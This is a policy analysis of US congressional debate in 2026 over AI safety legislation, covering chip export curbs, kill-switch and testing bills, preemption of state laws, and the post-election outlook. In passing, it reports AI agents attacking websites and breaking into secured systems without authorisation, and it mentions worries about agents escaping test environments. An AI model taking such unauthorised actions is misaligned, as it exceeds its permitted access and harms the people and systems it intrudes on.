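Neither party has a single view of AI. Among Republicans, China hawks such as Banks mainly want to keep China from getting American chips and models. Populists such as Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and, outside Congress, the strategist Steve Bannon distrust large technology companies. Hawley worries about workers, children and people who live near data centres, and also wants to ensure that frontier models don't "blow up the internet and/or the world".

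Other Republicans oppose most new rules. House Speaker Mike Johnson complained in September that legislatures tend "to cover things up with red tape", according to the Associated Press's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing* (2026). John Thune, who leads the Senate's Republicans, and Ted Cruz, who chairs its Commerce Committee, have looked for a compromise and want a law limited to the worst dangers.

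Security-minded Democrats such as Mark Warner of Virginia and Jack Reed of Rhode Island share many of the concerns of intelligence officials. Warner and two other Democrats introduced a bill on AI risk management and security, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. Civil libertarians in the party worry more about the government's own use of technology. In November, 27 House Democrats wrote to Palantir and eleven other contractors about surveillance by the Department of Homeland Security, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026). Critics of large companies, such as Elizabeth Warren and the independent Bernie Sanders, think technology billionaires cannot police themselves.

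| Question | Republicans in favour | Democrats and independents in favour | Main opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter limits on AI chips for China | Banks | Warren, Schumer | Nvidia, and in 2025 the White House |
| Compulsory government testing | Hawley | Richard Blumenthal | Opponents of new federal rules |
| A kill switch for advanced AI | John Kennedy, Nathaniel Moran | Ted Lieu | Rand Paul |
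| National safety rules for the largest developers | Obernolte, Scott Franklin | Lori Trahan | Defenders of state laws, if the rules override them |
| An end to the race for superintelligence | Bannon | Sanders | Trump |

People on the same side often want different things. Banks supports limits on chip sales to beat China, while Warren also sees them as a way to restrain Nvidia. Sanders and Bannon appeared together in September at a rally against the race to superintelligence, according to The Business Times' *Why Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon are agreeing on AI*, but that doesn't mean they would support the same bill.

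Civil libertarians have found Republican allies on state AI laws. At a panel on 1 December, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, and Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, both opposed a broad federal override of state AI rules. Fiefia would have states handle fraud, deepfakes and children's safety, and the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

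### Early bills and a lopsided vote

Senators from both parties were working on catastrophic risk well before the attack on Hugging Face. In April 2024 the Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, the Democrat Reed and the independent Angus King published a framework for overseeing frontier models that might help someone build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or carry out cyberattacks. That December they turned it into a bill to create a review office in the Commerce Department. They called it the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act, presenting safety review as part of staying ahead. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended about two weeks later, and Romney retired.

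In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from Trump's tax and spending bill. Even Ted Cruz, who had promoted the moratorium, voted to remove it. Some senators wanted to protect state laws on children or musicians, and others wanted states to regulate frontier models. The vote therefore doesn't show that they agreed on AI safety, though people often cite it as proof.

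Hawley and Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, introduced a much more demanding bill that September. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would make developers put their most advanced systems through an Energy Department testing programme. Developers who deployed a system without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day. A year later the two senators were still asking for a vote.

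The defence act for 2026 became law with a steering committee on future AI and an order for a standard way to assess the Pentagon's models. These provisions were easier to agree on because they gave work to the Pentagon, not to the companies that build the models. Banks's GAIN AI Act would have cost Nvidia money by giving American buyers first claim on advanced chips. Nvidia lobbied against it with the White House's support, and negotiators dropped it from the defence act.

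### Republicans against Republicans in September 2026

The attack on Hugging Face and technology leaders' calls for a slowdown gave these efforts new energy. Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the attack. He and Blumenthal then wrote to congressional leaders, demanding a vote on their bill and telling them that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Sanders arranged for experts to brief fellow senators on 16 September.

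On 14 September, Trump called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). He also said existing law was enough. These views put him at odds with senior Republican senators. On the night of the technology leaders' appeal, Thune had spoken to Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, about their joint bill.

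Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating what looked like a trade. The government would gain powers over developers, and in return companies would no longer face separate state laws on some of the same risks. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes four main parts, all of them still under discussion:

- The commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable care to prevent harm.
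- The secretary could send government auditors to test products.
- If the government wanted to block a dangerous model, a company could challenge the decision in federal court.
- States could not enforce their own laws on certain risks from AI models.

If auditors found, for example, that an unreleased model could break into a hospital's network, the government could try to stop the release, and the developer could ask a judge to overrule it. Fable 5's developer had no such designated route in June. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable" care, which would heavily affect a company's costs.

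*Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reports that the talks ran into trouble over how far the law should go. By 29 September they had stalled. In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), Cruz said that there was still no bipartisan agreement on the bill and that he was "frustrated by that".

A simpler proposal failed because one Republican, Paul, objected. On 16 September Kennedy, of Louisiana, asked the Senate to advance his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. The bill would require a kill switch in every advanced AI model sold in the United States and let the developer decide when to use it. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence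 risks* (2026).

Paul's example illustrates a real problem. A mandate has to define "advanced AI", and a loose definition could cover harmless products. Paul accepted that the dangers of superintelligence deserved attention, since he offered a bipartisan committee to study them. Kennedy refused the offer because he thought another study would only cause delay.

### Who would hold the power

The bills agree on the danger much more than on who should deal with it.

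| Proposal | Main sponsors | Who would hold the power | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley, Blumenthal | Energy Department | Sponsors still seeking a vote in September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte, Trahan | Commerce secretary, with licensed auditors | Introduced 23 July 2026; no floor vote reported |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu, Nathaniel Moran | Developers, with a shutdown power for the homeland security secretary | Introduced 23 July 2026; no floor vote reported |
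| AI Emergency Button Act | Kennedy | Developers alone | Blocked by Paul |
| Senate draft | Thune, Cruz, Klobuchar | Commerce secretary and federal courts | Stalled in September 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders, Greg Casar | A new federal agency | Introduced in September 2026 |

Sponsors from both parties mostly prefer civilian departments, and none of these proposals gives the main power to the Pentagon or the NSA. Hawley and Blumenthal, who chose the Energy Department, come closest to giving a security agency control of testing. Trump, by contrast, has relied on the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence.

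The FRONTIER Act has the broadest support of the House bills, with 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November. Large developers would have to write plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and heed auditors, while companies that only use other firms' models would have much lighter duties. The commerce secretary could suspend the development or use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Obernolte as saying the bill would also keep the United States the global leader in AI.

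Sanders and Casar's bill would go much further, banning superintelligence and pausing advanced AI development until Congress had set up an agency to protect the public. According to Crowell & Moring, the abilities that count as superintelligence under the bill include getting into secured systems without authorisation. OpenAI's agents did that in July. If one such ability were enough, the ban would cover models that already exist, and the bill would cost the industry far more than its title suggests.

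### Chips and the defence bill for 2027

Limits on chip sales have advanced further in Congress than any bill on model safety. By 4 December, House and Senate leaders had approved adding three measures to the annual defence bill: the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act, according to unnamed people quoted by Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last to agree. Warren summed up the three measures as no chips for China, no equipment to make them, and tags that show which country a chip goes to.

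The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 in January to back the AI Overwatch Act. As introduced, the bill would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain chip exports to China, according to Kasanmascheff in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. Congress could then block a licence with a joint resolution, but the president could veto it, and overriding the veto would take two-thirds of both houses.

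Some conservatives still object. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026), a former Republican congressman, argues for a defence bill without measures that he thinks would harm the American AI chip industry. A similar argument helped to defeat Banks's measure a year earlier.

None of the three measures deals with the safety of American models. A member of Congress could vote for all three and tell voters he had acted on AI and national security without changing anything about OpenAI's test network.

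### What the election changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. By 12 November they had won at least 255 of the 435 House seats and, with the independents who sit with them, at least 55 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). They take control on 3 January 2027, when any bill that has not become law lapses and has to be reintroduced.

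The new majorities can pass a bill in the House but can't make it law on their own. Most bills need 60 votes to advance in the Senate, so the 55 Democrats and independents would need five Republicans. Trump has promised to veto Democratic legislation. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in a full House and 67 in a full Senate, so they would need about 35 House Republicans and 12 Republican senators. No AI safety bill has shown that much support, although the chip measures might attract it.

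The Democrats can investigate without any Republican votes. National Law Review reports that House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier AI companies to tell Congress about misalignment and safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. For now the companies can refuse, but committee chairs can issue subpoenas from January. The chairs could also press the Pentagon for its report on the Minab strike, or ask the NSA for the classified framework under EO 14409. The administration might resist, and much of what members learned about the framework would have to stay secret.

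Maria Cantwell of Washington, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has described her plans in more detail than any other incoming leader. Her 7 October framework names cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, loss of human control, and autonomous agents that escape secure test environments. NIST would write standards for AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm, and independent auditors would check that developers met them before release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. She also wants an emergency line to China, similar to the planned incident channel.

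Reed is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Adam Smith of Washington is in line to chair its House counterpart. Reed's part in the 2024 framework suggests that he takes catastrophic risk seriously, but it is unclear whether he would now support compulsory testing. Warner, who could chair the Senate Intelligence Committee, has proposed a NIST-led process for testing and verifying AI models.

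Democrats also disagree about how to organise the work. John Hickenlooper of Colorado wants a Senate select committee on AI, while Chris Van Hollen of Maryland prefers a joint one with the House. Cruz thinks taking the subject away from his committee and others "makes no sense", but he hopes the parties can find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" next year, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

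The election may have made that harder, because Democrats now have less reason to give up state laws in exchange for federal ones. In June, Obernolte and Trahan released a draft package that would have blocked, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, according to Trahan's office, frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would become federal matters. On 19 November, after the election, Trahan published a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act that would generally let states enforce laws at least as protective as the federal one.

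Many Republicans and companies accept federal rules partly because they want one set of rules for the whole country. A developer that had to follow federal law as well as California's and New York's might prefer to have no federal law. Trahan's change may please Democrats, but it gives the Republicans whose votes they still need less reason to support federal rules.

### Whether agreement survives a bill with costs

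One explanation for the agreement so far is that when bills are framed in terms of security, Republicans can vote for them to beat China and Democrats can vote for them to restrain powerful companies. A more cynical explanation is that the agreement will last only until a bill imposes a burden on someone.

The chip measures are weaker evidence for the first explanation than they seem. They would impose real costs and still have support from both parties, but Banks could make the same security argument in 2025, when he lost. Nvidia has told investors not to expect revenue from China, so the measures threaten less business than they once did.

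Security language has done less to help bills on American models. Hawley and Blumenthal's warning about "rogue AI agent swarms" attacking public websites sounds as alarming as anything in the debate on chips, but their bill has not received a vote. No foreign government sent those agents, and the companies that would pay for testing are the ones Washington is counting on to beat China.

The fight over electricity bills is better evidence that costs divide the parties. In September the Senate took up a bill that told utility regulators to consider charging data centres and other large customers for the grid upgrades they need. It had passed the House 417–3 but fell short in the Senate, 57–43, partly because Democrats wanted the charges to be compulsory and partly because they had little wish to help the bill's Republican sponsor before an election.

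Six days after the election, however, the Senate voted 73–25 to advance another energy bill, which directs federal regulators to protect ratepayers from some of the costs of data centres and changes the federal permitting process. Although the vote only advanced the bill, it shows that costs need not end an agreement if each party gets something it wants. The stalled Senate draft on AI safety was an attempt at a similar bargain.

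Both explanations understate the influence of the people who decide what Congress votes on. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who helps lead the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus, thought in September that several AI bills already had enough support to pass and that the obstacle was "very much a leadership issue". He may have been too optimistic, since co-sponsoring a bill is easier than voting for it against the president's wishes. Johnson did not bring the bills to a vote before the election, so Beyer's view had not been tested by then.

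From January, Democratic leaders can hold those votes, but Trump can veto any bill that passes. Their best chance of avoiding a veto may be the next annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. If Reed and Smith added compulsory testing of frontier models to it, Republicans in Congress, and then Trump, would have to choose between accepting the tests and holding up a bill that the armed forces depend on.
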